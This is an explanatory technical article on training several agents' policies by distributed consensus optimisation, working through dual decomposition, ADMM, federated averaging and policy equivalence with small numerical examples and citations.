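# Training multiple agents' policies by distributed consensus optimisation

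## What problem does consensus training solve?

Distributed consensus optimisation is a family of methods for finding one set of values that suits several learners when each can measure only its own part of the objective. Each learner keeps its own copy of the values, improves it on its own data, and exchanges information with the others until all the copies agree. In *Distributed Optimization Methods for Multi-Robot Systems*, Shorinwa, Halsted and colleagues (2023) formulate joint map-building, tracking a moving vehicle and training neural networks as problems of this kind. When the values are the weights of a policy network, which controls how an agent behaves, consensus means that all the agents learn the same policy.

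### Policies and returns

An agent is a robot or program that acts on its surroundings, called the environment. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The policy is usually written π_θ(a|s), where θ is the set of numbers that define it, in most modern work the weights of a neural network. An agent that cannot see the full state acts on its observations instead, and often on a memory of past ones.

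After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards over a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Both the policy and the environment are random, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and training maximises the expected return. Roboticists often use costs instead of rewards. *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) minimises the expected total cost over the steps of a movement. The two conventions are equivalent, since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

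Reinforcement learning is the search for a good policy by trial and error. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a method called REINFORCE as one of the simplest ways to do it. The agent runs its policy to the end of an episode and then, for every step t, changes its weights by the rule

θ ← θ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

where α is a small step size and G is the return from step t onwards. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make the action just taken more probable. Multiplying by G makes that push strong after a good outcome and weak after a poor one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many of the experiments on teams of agents use, refines the idea by limiting how far one update can move the policy.

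All such methods need many trials. Yahya and colleagues argue that learning a policy that works across a wide range of real conditions takes more, and more varied, experience than one robot can practically collect. Several robots could collect it together, if there is a way to turn their separate experience into one policy.

### One objective, many copies

Suppose there are n agents, and agent i can evaluate a function fᵢ(θ), the cost of using the weights θ as judged on its own experience. The goal is to

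minimise f₁(θ) + f₂(θ) + … + fₙ(θ)

over a single θ. No agent can do this alone, because no agent knows the other terms. Shorinwa and colleagues therefore give each agent a local copy θᵢ of the variables and restate the problem:

minimise f₁(θ₁) + f₂(θ₂) + … + fₙ(θₙ), subject to θᵢ = θⱼ for every pair of agents i and j that can communicate.

The two problems have the same solution because copies that satisfy the constraint are all identical, which makes the two sums equal. If the communication network is connected, the constraint only needs to require equality between neighbours, since θ₁ = θ₂ and θ₂ = θ₃ imply θ₁ = θ₃. When a central computer takes part, the constraint usually takes the form θᵢ = z for every i, where z is the consensus variable.

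The terms of the objective now have no variables in common, so each agent can work on its own term without knowing the others'. Only the equality constraint links the agents, and it contains no data.

A small example shows why the constraint needs more than one round of averaging. Let f₁(θ) = (θ − 1)² and f₂(θ) = 3(θ − 3)². If each agent minimises its own cost, agent 1 reaches θ = 1 and agent 2 reaches θ = 3, which average to 2. But the total cost is lowest at θ = 2.5, because agent 2's cost rises faster away from its minimum. The two minimisers alone don't contain this information, so consensus algorithms recover it through repeated exchange between agents. The most common such algorithm in this field, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), uses a penalty on disagreement and a running correction for each agent.

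The copied variable can be something other than a policy. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) keeps the agents' policies separate and gives each agent a copy of a single number, the Lagrange multiplier for a constraint on the whole team. Each copy must equal the average of its neighbours' copies.

When the copies are policies, there are two things one might compare: the weights and the behaviour. Two networks of the same design with equal weights are the same policy, but two networks with different weights may also give the same action probabilities. The standard measure of difference in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

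D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)].

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If one policy chooses left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and another chooses each with 0.5, the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.37 using natural logarithms, and the divergence of the second from the first is about 0.51. A method that uses KL divergence therefore has to fix the order. Comparing whole policies means averaging the divergence over the states the agents visit.

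### Separate practice and a shared environment

The same formulation covers two situations that differ in an important way.

In separate practice, several learners work on their own instances of a task to obtain one policy. Yahya and colleagues gave each of four robot arms its own door and trained one network to open doors from camera images. Here fᵢ(θ) is the expected cost when arm i uses the weights θ on its own door. The other arms do not affect that cost, so the sum separates exactly as written above. The equality constraint is also harmless in principle, because the engineers wanted a single policy trained on all the doors. A policy trained on one robot and one door succeeded there but failed when they tried it on an unseen door or moved the camera.

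The standard model of several agents acting at the same time in a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the present state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent, which may also depend on everyone's actions. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which each agent sees only its own observations. If all the agents have the same reward function, the game is cooperative.

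In *DiNNO*, Yu, Vincent and Schwager (2021) simulate three pursuers trying to catch a faster evader among obstacles. The evader runs directly away from the nearest pursuer, so one pursuer's position changes what the other two can achieve.

The simplest case has two agents and one decision. Each agent presses a left or a right button, and both receive a reward of 1 if they press the same side and 0 if they do not. Let agent 1 press left with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. The expected reward is

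J(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

The term 2pq couples the two policies, so J cannot be written as a function of p plus a function of q. If it could, J(0,0) + J(1,1) would equal J(0,1) + J(1,0), but in this game the first sum is 2 and the second is 0.

Agent 1 therefore has no fixed objective of its own. The slope of J with respect to p is 2q − 1, so agent 1 does best by always pressing left if agent 2 presses left 60% of the time, and by always pressing right if agent 2 drifts to 40%. The local-copy formulation treats agent 1's objective as f₁(θ₁), but it is really f₁(θ₁, θ₂), which changes whenever agent 2 learns. Researchers call this nonstationarity, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) surveys attempts to handle it.

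Shorinwa and colleagues rewrite a multi-robot reinforcement-learning objective as a separable sum, using the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. This separation is correct for the problem they state, where each robot's reward depends only on its own state and action. It also requires that no robot's actions alter another robot's state. The separation therefore holds for four arms at four doors, which meet both conditions, but not for the pursuers.

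*Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (2020), a paper on voltage control in electricity grids, restores the form by having every agent keep a copy of the whole team's policy while carrying out only its own part. In the button game, agent 1 would hold a pair (p₁, q₁) and agent 2 a pair (p₂, q₂), and agent 1's objective would be the reward the team would earn if both followed agent 1's pair. That objective depends on only one copy, so the sum separates again. But agent 2 is actually following its own pair, so until the copies agree, agent 1 cannot directly observe the objective it is supposed to improve.

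### Why the learners do not simply pool their data

Consensus training lets agents learn a policy without sending all their experience to one computer. Yu and colleagues list three problems with central training for a group of robots on a wireless network. Collecting the data takes longer as its volume grows or the links weaken, everything stops if the collecting machine fails, and privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation may forbid the transfer. Shorinwa and colleagues add that competing manufacturers could cooperate without exposing proprietary data, since the robots exchange weights or gradients instead of sensor readings. However, weights and gradients are computed from the raw data and may reveal some of it.

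Physical robots can also sit idle during training. In the ordinary form of the algorithm that Yahya and colleagues used, the arms stand still while the computer trains the network, which can take hours, whereas updating one robot's own simple controller takes a few seconds. They ran both processes at once, so the arms kept practising. Each robot kept its own recordings and sent only updates to the network's weights, which are typically much smaller than camera images and high-frequency joint data. This saving shrinks or reverses for very large networks. Their system avoided the waiting and the transfer of raw recordings, but it still had a single point of failure because it relied on a central server to hold the shared weights.

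Shorinwa and colleagues observe that distributed algorithms need more iterations than centralised ones and often more computing time, particularly on small problems. They also note that few studies have compared the two systematically. For a handful of robots with a good connection and no privacy concerns, pooling their data may well be the better choice.

### The methods used for comparison

Experiments on consensus training compare it with three other approaches. In centralised training, one learner has access to every agent's experience. It may also choose every agent's actions, but the number of joint actions then grows exponentially. Four agents with four actions each have 256 joint actions, and ten have more than a million. Amato reports that the most common arrangement is therefore centralised training for decentralised execution, in which agents share information while they learn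 and later act on their own observations.

In fully independent training, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. How much performance this loses depends on the problem. Yu and colleagues ran an image-recognition test in which each robot held labelled pictures of only one handwritten digit. Robots that trained alone reached roughly 10% accuracy, about what guessing would give, while a network trained on all the pictures reached 98.5%. Agents that share an environment also face nonstationarity, and Terry and colleagues write that decentralised learning loses its convergence guarantees as a result. Amato makes the narrower claim that independent Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and picks the best, may fail to converge, but that independent policy-gradient learners reach a local optimum under mild assumptions, provided they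 all run the same algorithm and update at the same time.

With parameter sharing, all agents use one set of network weights from the start, and every agent's experience updates it. The agents can still behave differently because they see different things and because designers often add each agent's index to its observations. Terry and colleagues proved that, with this index, one policy can reproduce every agent's optimal policy.

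*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) points out that parameter sharing amounts to imposing the constraint θᵢ = θⱼ on all the agents. This makes it the method closest to consensus training. Parameter sharing enforces the constraint at every moment but needs a central process to gather the agents' experience. Consensus training lets the agents' copies of the policy differ during training, and each agent can keep its experience local. Yu and colleagues present their algorithm in these terms, as a way to reach one shared policy without a central trainer.

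Amato notes that the standard implementations of independent PPO, including those behind its most impressive results, use parameter sharing. A baseline labelled "independent" in a published comparison may therefore already meet the constraint that consensus training is meant to satisfy.

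## How is one objective split into local updates and a central step?

Agents that don't share their data still need to learn how strongly the other agents' objectives depend on the shared values. Dual decomposition conveys this information through Lagrange multipliers on the disagreement between the agents' copies of those values. ADMM adds a penalty that makes the multipliers more reliable. Let x be the shared variable, which is a single number in the worked example below and the vector of network weights θ when the copies are policies.

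In the example two agents have the costs

f₁(x) = x²/2 and f₂(x) = 3(x − 4)²/2.

Agent 1 alone would choose x = 0, and agent 2 alone would choose x = 4. The total cost is lowest where the slopes of their costs sum to zero, x + 3(x − 4) = 0, which gives x = 3 and a total cost of 6. Averaging their separate choices gives x = 2, where the total cost is 8.

### A price on disagreement

Give each agent its own copy and require x₁ = x₂. The Lagrangian of this problem adds the constraint to the objective, multiplied by a number y:

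L(x₁, x₂, y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + y(x₁ − x₂).

The number y is the dual variable. When the copies agree, the added term is zero for any y. The lowest value of L over all pairs of copies, written g(y), therefore cannot exceed the joint minimum cost, because those pairs include the ones that agree. In the example, g(y) = −(2/3)y² − 4y, which has a maximum of 6 at y = −3, equal to the joint minimum. For convex problems, those whose cost curves never bend downwards, the highest lower bound equals the joint minimum under mild conditions, so the task becomes finding the y that maximises g(y).

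The Lagrangian is useful because it separates:

L = [f₁(x₁) + y x₁] + [f₂(x₂) − y x₂].

Each bracket contains only one copy, so once the agents know y they can minimise at the same time without consulting each other. The slope of g at y is x₁ − x₂, the disagreement that remains after they have done so. (A small change in y also shifts the two minimisers, but at a minimum a small shift has no first-order effect on the cost.) To raise g, the method moves y in proportion to the disagreement. One round of dual decomposition is therefore

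x₁ ← argmin f₁(x) + yx

x₂ ← argmin f₂(x) − yx

y ← y + α(x₁ − x₂)

where argmin means "the x that minimises" and α is a step size. In the example the local minimisations have exact solutions, x₁ = −y and x₂ = 4 + y/3. Starting from y = 0 with α = 0.5, the rounds run as follows.

| y | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| −2 | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 |
| −2.67 | 2.67 | 3.11 | −0.44 |
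| −2.89 | 2.89 | 3.04 | −0.15 |

The dual variable tends to −3 and both copies tend to 3, the joint optimum.

Each of the n agents has its own dual variable yᵢ and minimises fᵢ(x) + yᵢx. The dual variables must sum to zero, since otherwise the term −(y₁ + … + yₙ)z in the Lagrangian would have no lower bound as z varies. The update yᵢ ← yᵢ + α(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the average of the agents' copies xᵢ, keeps the sum at zero. Each round, a central step gathers the copies and broadcasts their average.

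### The market reading and its history

The dual variable works like a price, p = −y, for a good that agent 1 supplies and agent 2 buys. At price p, agent 1 supplies x₁ = p units and agent 2 demands x₂ = 4 − p/3. At a price of 0, agent 2 demands 4 units and agent 1 supplies none, so the price rises to 2, then to 2.67, and approaches 3, where supply and demand both equal 3 units. At that price, agent 1's marginal cost equals agent 2's marginal saving.

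*Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) describes dual decomposition as the simplest algorithm for tâtonnement, the economist Léon Walras's term for a market moving towards equilibrium as prices rise under excess demand and fall under excess supply. It credits the general idea of dual decomposition to Everett, in the early 1960s.

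Related methods appeared at about the same time in economic planning. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, split a large problem with linear costs and constraints into parts linked by a coordinator. The coordinator announces prices, and the manager of each part proposes the plan that is best at those prices. The coordinator then works out the best mix of new and earlier proposals, which yields new prices. The method ends after a finite number of rounds, and Dantzig and Wolfe saw it as a rationale for decentralised decisions within a firm. Unlike the price update above, it stores old proposals and combines them.

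*Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Liptak, 1965) reversed the flow of information. The centre allocates quantities of resources to the sectors of an economy, and the sectors report shadow prices, the value to them of one more unit of each resource. Kornai and Liptak modelled this exchange as a game between the centre and the team of sectors and applied the method to a long-term macroeconomic plan.

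Planners also ran into the main practical drawback of price adjustment. Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, recounts that Malinvaud, a French economist who designed planning procedures in the 1960s, objected that gradient methods approach the optimum very slowly. He thought a real planner could manage only a few rounds, receiving a few numbers from each enterprise per round. In policy training a round can be even more demanding, because each local minimisation may be a long run of reinforcement learning.

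### Where prices alone fail

Plain dual decomposition is sensitive to the step size α. In the example, each round multiplies the error in y by 1 − 4α/3. After one round, a step of 0.75 reaches the answer and a step of 0.5 leaves a third of the error, but any step above 1.5 makes the error grow. With α = 2, y goes 0, −8, 5.33, −16.89. The safe range depends on the curvature of both costs (the 4/3 is 1/1 + 1/3), and neither agent has access to the other's curvature.

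Flat or straight-sided costs cause worse problems. If the two costs are instead |x| and |x − 4|, any shared value between 0 and 4 is optimal, with a total cost of 4. Starting from y = 0 with α = 0.5, the first update gives y = −2. The method then breaks down because agent 1 must minimise |x| − 2x, which falls without limit as x grows.

Even at the correct price, y = −1, the agents may not agree. Agent 1 is indifferent between all x ≥ 0 and agent 2 between all x ≤ 4, so agent 1 may choose 10 and agent 2 may choose −5. Davenport and Romberg, in optimisation course notes at Georgia Tech, state that the optimal prices determine the solution if the Lagrangian at those prices has only one minimiser, which rules this out. Baumol and Fabian showed the same difficulty in the theory of the firm in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* (1964). They found that in many cases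 no set of internal prices will lead independent divisions to the decisions that are best for the company.

This weakness matters for policies because a neural network usually has many weight settings that perform equally well. Boyd (2015), in *Distributed Optimization via Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, says that dual decomposition needs many assumptions to work and is often slow.

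### What the quadratic penalty adds

In 1969 Hestenes and Powell proposed adding a second term, a quadratic penalty on disagreement. The result is the augmented Lagrangian:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + y(x₁ − x₂) + (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂)².

The extra term, whose weight ρ is positive, is zero whenever the copies agree, so it does not change the solution. Minimising this function over both copies together and then setting y ← y + ρ(x₁ − x₂) gives the method of multipliers. In the example, each round of this method multiplies the error in y by 1/(1 + 4ρ/3), which is below 1, so the method converges for every positive ρ. The penalty also gives the local problems a minimum in cases like |x| − 2x, because a quadratic term eventually exceeds any linear one.

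Expanding the square in the penalty produces the term −ρx₁x₂, which contains both copies, so the agents can no longer minimise independently.

ADMM restores the separation by linking the agents through the consensus variable z and alternating between two updates. The agents update their copies in parallel with z fixed, then the centre updates z with the copies fixed. Glowinski and Marrocco, and Gabay and Mercier, introduced the method in the mid-1970s. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it stayed little known partly because it came long before large distributed computers, and they argue in their 2011 review that it suits distributed problems in statistics and machine learning.

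### The three steps of consensus ADMM

For n agents the constraint is xᵢ = z for every i, and the augmented Lagrangian is the sum over agents of

fᵢ(xᵢ) + yᵢ·(xᵢ − z) + (ρ/2)‖xᵢ − z‖².

When x is a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Now define the scaled dual variable uᵢ = yᵢ/ρ. Completing the square turns the last two terms into

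(ρ/2)‖xᵢ − z + uᵢ‖² − (ρ/2)‖uᵢ‖².

The final piece contains neither xᵢ nor z, so it does not affect either minimisation. What remains gives the three steps of a round.

In the local step, each agent i sets xᵢ ← argmin fᵢ(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − (z − uᵢ)‖². The first term is the agent's own objective, and the second penalises distance from the target z − uᵢ.

**Central step.** The centre chooses the z that minimises the sum of ‖xᵢ + uᵢ − z‖² over all agents. Setting the slope to zero gives Σ(xᵢ + uᵢ − z) = 0, and therefore

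z ← (1/n) Σ(xᵢ + uᵢ).

The central step is an average because the penalty is quadratic, and the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. A penalty on absolute distance would give the median.

**Dual step.** Each agent sets uᵢ ← uᵢ + xᵢ − z, adding its latest disagreement to a running total.

The central step chooses z so that the updated scaled dual variables, whose sum is Σ(uᵢ + xᵢ) − nz, sum to zero. From the second round on, the uᵢ therefore cancel in the central step and z is the average of the copies. The dual variables still shift the target that each agent aims at.

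With ρ = 1 the local steps in the example are x₁ = (z − u₁)/2 and x₂ = (12 + z − u₂)/4. Starting from zero, the rounds are:

| Round | x₁ | x₂ | z | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.625 | −2.625 | 2.625 |
| limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The distance from z to the joint optimum halves every round. Agent 1's copy is below the average in every round, so u₁ becomes steadily more negative and the agent's target, z − u₁, rises towards 6. Its own cost is lowest at 0, so its copy settles at 3. Agent 2's target is 0 in every round. Its own cost is lowest at 4 and is three times as steep as agent 1's, so its copy is at 3 from the first round. In the limit, u₁ is −3, the same multiplier that dual decomposition found.

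ADMM also works for the straight-sided costs |x| and |x − 4|. With ρ = 1, starting from zero, the copies are (0, 1) after the first and second local steps, then (0.5, 0.5) from the third onwards. This is one of many optimal answers, with a total cost of 4.

Boyd and colleagues interpret the local step statistically when fᵢ is a negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly x fits agent i's data. The penalty then acts as a prior belief about x, a bell curve centred on the target z − uᵢ that narrows as ρ increases. Each agent combines this prior with its own data and reports its best estimate of x. The centre does not need to know what type of data each agent used, or how much.

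The centre can also have its own objective term g(z), such as a penalty on large weights. The central step then minimises g(z) + (nρ/2)‖z − x̄ − ū‖², where x̄ and ū are the averages of the copies and of the scaled dual variables. The centre averages first, then moves the result towards lower values of g. With this term, the dual variables generally do not sum to zero, so the centre has to include them in the average.

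Boyd and colleagues prove that if the costs are convex and the ordinary Lagrangian has a saddle point, then for any fixed positive ρ the copies approach agreement and the total cost approaches its minimum. This still holds when the local minimisation is approximate, as long as the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. That matters for policies, whose local step is never exact. However, the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because their costs are not convex.

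The theorem does cover a small classification example in Boyd's 2015 lectures. Boyd divided 400 labelled points in the plane among 20 groups in the worst possible way, so that each group held only positive or only negative examples. A group learns nothing useful on its own, because a rule that gives every point the same label fits its data perfectly. The dual variables let the groups find a common dividing line without exchanging points.

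In Boyd and colleagues' experience, ADMM often reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of rounds but can then be very slow to reach high accuracy. In an example from the same lectures, a regression on about 30 gigabytes of data, split into 80 parts on ten machines, took about 15 rounds and five to six minutes. Five of those minutes went on preparatory matrix calculations, which the machines did once and reused, and later rounds took between half a second and two seconds each. Policy training has no such one-time calculation to reuse, because the agents must do new learning in every local step.

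### Residuals and the choice of ρ

Two residuals measure how far ADMM is from the solution. The primal residual is the remaining disagreement, made up of the differences xᵢ − z. The dual residual is ρ times the change in z since the previous round, and it measures how far the agents' gradients are from summing to zero.

The link between slopes and changes in z comes from the local step. At the minimum, the slope of fᵢ at xᵢ, plus the old yᵢ, plus ρ(xᵢ − old z), equals zero. The dual step replaces yᵢ with yᵢ + ρ(xᵢ − new z). Putting the two together gives

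slope of fᵢ at xᵢ + new yᵢ = −ρ(new z − old z).

At the joint optimum the left side is zero for every agent, and because the yᵢ sum to zero, the slopes do too. If z is still moving, the slopes do not yet sum to zero. The dual step uses ρ as its step size because this leaves the movement of z as the only error in the condition.

Both residuals have to be small. If ρ = 100 in the example, the first round gives x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.117 and z = 0.058. The copies nearly agree, but on a value far from 3, and the dual residual is large, at 100 × 0.058 = 5.8 for each agent. If ρ = 0.01, the first round gives x₂ = 3.99 and z = 1.99, so the dual residual is only 0.02 but each copy is about 2 away from z. Boyd and colleagues show that the total cost is close to its minimum when both residuals are small, and they suggest stopping when each falls below a tolerance of about one part in a thousand or ten thousand.

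In the example, the method converges to 3 for any positive ρ, but at very different speeds. With ρ = 1 the error halves every round. In the long run it shrinks by about 2% a round with ρ = 100 and by less than 1% with ρ = 0.01. A large ρ ties the copies so tightly to z that they hardly move, while a small ρ lets them move to their own optima and changes the multipliers slowly.

Boyd and colleagues recommend a simple rule for adjusting ρ during the run. It doubles ρ when the primal residual is more than ten times the dual residual, and halves ρ when the dual residual is more than ten times the primal. The scaled dual variables uᵢ = yᵢ/ρ must also be rescaled, so each uᵢ doubles when ρ halves. The convergence theorem still holds if ρ stops changing after a finite number of rounds.

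This rule depends on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost and ρ by 100 leaves the movement of the copies unchanged but makes the dual residual 100 times larger. That is awkward in reinforcement learning, where the designer often chooses the scale of the reward arbitrarily.

Agents with very different local objectives may also need different penalties. *Adaptive Consensus ADMM for Distributed Optimization* (2017) gives each worker its own penalty weight, which can vary between rounds. The central step then becomes a weighted average in which copies with larger penalty weights count more.

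### Averaging without dual variables

Some methods drop the dual variables. The agents train locally, and the centre averages the results. FedAvg and FedProx, two widely used algorithms for federated learning (training one model on data that stay on many devices), work this way. FedAvg takes several gradient steps on each device between averages, and FedProx adds a quadratic penalty for straying from the last average.

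Setting u₁ = u₂ = 0 in the example, with ρ = 1, gives the FedProx version. The average goes 1.5, 2.06, 2.27 and converges to 2.4. At that point agent 1's local step returns 1.2 and agent 2's returns 3.6, which average to 2.4 again. The agents' slopes at these local values are 1.2 and −1.2, so they cancel. At the shared value of 2.4, however, the slopes are 2.4 and −4.8, so the total cost would still fall if x increased.

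For a general ρ the stopping point is 6(1 + ρ)/(3 + 2ρ), which leaves an error of 3/(3 + 2ρ).

| ρ | Stopping point | Share of the distance to it left after each round |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 84% |
| 100 | 2.99 | 98% |

With a very small ρ, each agent moves to its own optimum, and the centre takes the plain average of 0 and 4, which is 2. Weighting each optimum by the curvature of that agent's cost would give the correct answer, (1 × 0 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3, but for a neural network the curvature is a matrix with one row per weight, which is far too large to compute and send.

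When ρ is very large, each agent moves only a little, by roughly the gradient of its own objective divided by ρ. The average of these small moves is a step of ordinary gradient descent on the total objective. Averaging then moves toward the right solution, but so slowly that it no longer saves communication.

Limiting the number of local gradient steps has the same effect. With steps of size 0.1, the example converges to 3 if each agent takes one step between averages, to 2.91 if it takes two, and to 2.39 if it takes ten. Pathak and Wainwright (2020) proved the general result for both kinds of algorithm in *FedSplit*. When the costs are convex, a limit of the averaging method is a true minimiser if each agent takes one exact gradient step per round, but generally not if it takes more. The penalised version balances the slopes of smoothed versions of the agents' costs, and these slopes generally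 differ from those of the costs themselves. Noise does not cause these errors, because Pathak and Wainwright assume that every agent uses all its data in every step.

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculated how large the error can be. Suppose every cost has curvature between μ and L, and let ζ be the typical (root-mean-square) size of the agents' individual slopes at the joint optimum, a measure of how strongly they pull against each other there. With penalty weight ρ, the stopping point lies within

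ζ(L − μ) / (2√(μL(μ + ρ)(L + ρ)))

of the optimum, and in the worst case it lies exactly that far away. In the example μ = 1, L = 3 and ζ = 3, so with ρ = 1 the bound is 0.612, against a true error of 0.6. The bound is zero if all the curvatures are equal, and it shrinks as ρ grows.

Wang also proved that, for quadratic costs, the trade-off in the table holds for every method in which the agents apply the same fixed rule to their gradients and keep no memory between rounds. For these methods, a guarantee of faster convergence always comes with a larger worst-case error. Penalised averaging and plain local gradient descent already achieve the best possible balance, so a different penalty of the same kind cannot remove the error.

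Methods with dual variables fall outside this class because those variables carry memory between rounds. ADMM with ρ = 1 halves the error each round and still converges to 3, and it only requires each agent to store one extra vector the size of the model. Starting from zero, ADMM and penalised averaging both reach 1.5 after the first round, then 2.25 and 2.06 respectively after the second, so a comparison over only a few rounds may show little benefit from the dual variables. FedSplit, the remedy that Pathak and Wainwright propose, also keeps memory on each device. It uses Peaceman–Rachford splitting, an older method equivalent to ADMM with an additional dual step between the local and central steps.

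Averaging alone is correct when all the agents' costs share a minimiser, because the agents then have nothing to trade off. Pathak and Wainwright consider this assumption unrealistic and add that if it held, there would be little point in sharing data. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) argues that modern networks are often large enough to fit every user's data perfectly, so that a common minimiser exists. Both points have some force for policies. A large enough network might open each of several doors as well as a network trained on that door alone, and averaging would then lose little. But fitting the training data perfectly does not make the minimiser unique, so a device with few examples may still benefit from the others' data. When the agents' costs conflict, as in the worked example, a larger network cannot help, and reaching the joint optimum requires a correction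 such as the dual variables.

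## What does it mean for policies to be identical, and what does it cost?

In the worked example, the constraint raises the total cost from zero, when each agent keeps its own choice, to 6 at the joint optimum. A better algorithm cannot reduce that increase. When the variables are policies, the loss in return can range from nothing to almost all of it, depending on what the policies must have in common and what each agent can see.

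### Equal weights and equal behaviour

Two policies are identical in the strictest sense when their weights are equal, θᵢ = θⱼ. A looser definition requires only that they give each action the same probability in every state. The loosest requires this only in a sample of states, usually those the agents visited during training.

Giving policies equal weights guarantees that they behave the same on the same input, but policies with different weights can also do so. For example, a policy with only two weights, v and w, might press a left button with probability σ(v·tanh(ws)), where s is a number describing the state. Here tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that many networks use, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Flipping the sign of the input to tanh flips the sign of its output, so (v, w) = (3, 1) and (v, w) = (−3, −1) give the same policy. Both press left 95%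 of the time when s = 2 and 5% of the time when s = −2.

The average of these two sets of weights is (0, 0), which gives a policy that presses left half the time in every state. One central step would erase everything the two agents had learned, even though they already behaved identically. Larger networks have many more equivalent settings, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. The danger is smaller when all the copies start from the same weights and a penalty keeps them close to z.

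Policies with nearly equal weights can also behave very differently. If a policy presses left with probability σ(ws) and the state is s = 100, then the probability is 99.3% for w = 0.05 and 0.7% for w = −0.05. The weights differ by only 0.1, but the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is 4.9.

How a method should measure disagreement therefore depends on whether the policies must have equal weights or equal behaviour. For equal weights, the natural penalty is the squared Euclidean distance ‖θᵢ − z‖², and the central step is an average. For equal behaviour, it is the KL divergence, and the central step depends on the order of the divergence's arguments. Suppose one policy presses left with probability 0.9 in some state and another with probability 0.5. The distribution q that minimises D(π₁‖q) + D(π₂‖q) presses left with probability 0.7, the ordinary average. Minimising D(q‖π₁)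 + D(q‖π₂) instead gives the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, which presses left with probability 0.75. A network cannot set its probabilities separately in each state, so the centre has to train the weights z to come close to these targets. This takes longer than averaging and requires a set of states on which to compare the policies.

The choice of states matters too. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known guarantee for a single learner that moves from policy π to policy π′:

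J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · max over s of D(π(·|s)‖π′(·|s)).

Here J is the expected return and L is an estimate of it from data that the old policy collected. The constant C is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, C is 39,600, so the guarantee is useful only if the policies are extremely close even in the state where they differ most. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses the same maximum over all states in its theory.

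Practical algorithms limit the average divergence over visited states instead. Kuba and colleagues set that limit at 0.06 in their experiments on the video game StarCraft II. Suppose two policies agree in 999 of 1,000 equally common states and have a divergence of 4.9 in the last one. The average is about 0.005, well within the limit, although the policies do nearly opposite things in one state. If that state is an emergency, a consensus method that checks only the average will fail to detect the disagreement that matters most.

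### The same policy in different positions

Agents with identical policies can act differently, because a policy's output depends on its input. Suppose two agents stand in different places on a strip of three squares, and they earn 1 if they press different buttons and 0 if they press the same one. If both follow the rule "press left if the other agent is to my right, and otherwise press right", they press different buttons every time.

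Designers often add an input that specifies each copy's job. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) uses several copies of one network, each assigned a different target. In its Cat Feeder task, every copy receives a vector with the position and remaining lifetime of its own feeding request, so copies with the same weights head for different places. Designers do the same with language models. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a system that looks up documents before answering a question. One set of weights rewrites the query, selects the documents and writes the answer, and the shared version beat earlier systems that did not share parameters.

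### When sharing costs nothing

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, describe a class of cooperative games in which one shared policy should do as well as any set of separate policies. They call a Markov game homogeneous if it meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions. The state consists of one local state per agent, and the local states all come from the same set.
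2. Exchanging agents changes only their labels. If two agents trade local states and actions, the chances of each next state stay the same apart from the exchange, and the two agents trade rewards.
3. Each agent has an observation function that turns the full state into that agent's own view. The function loses no information, and exchanging two agents exchanges their views.

Their theorem states that in such a game, the best team return is the same whether the agents have separate policies or all apply one policy to their own views.

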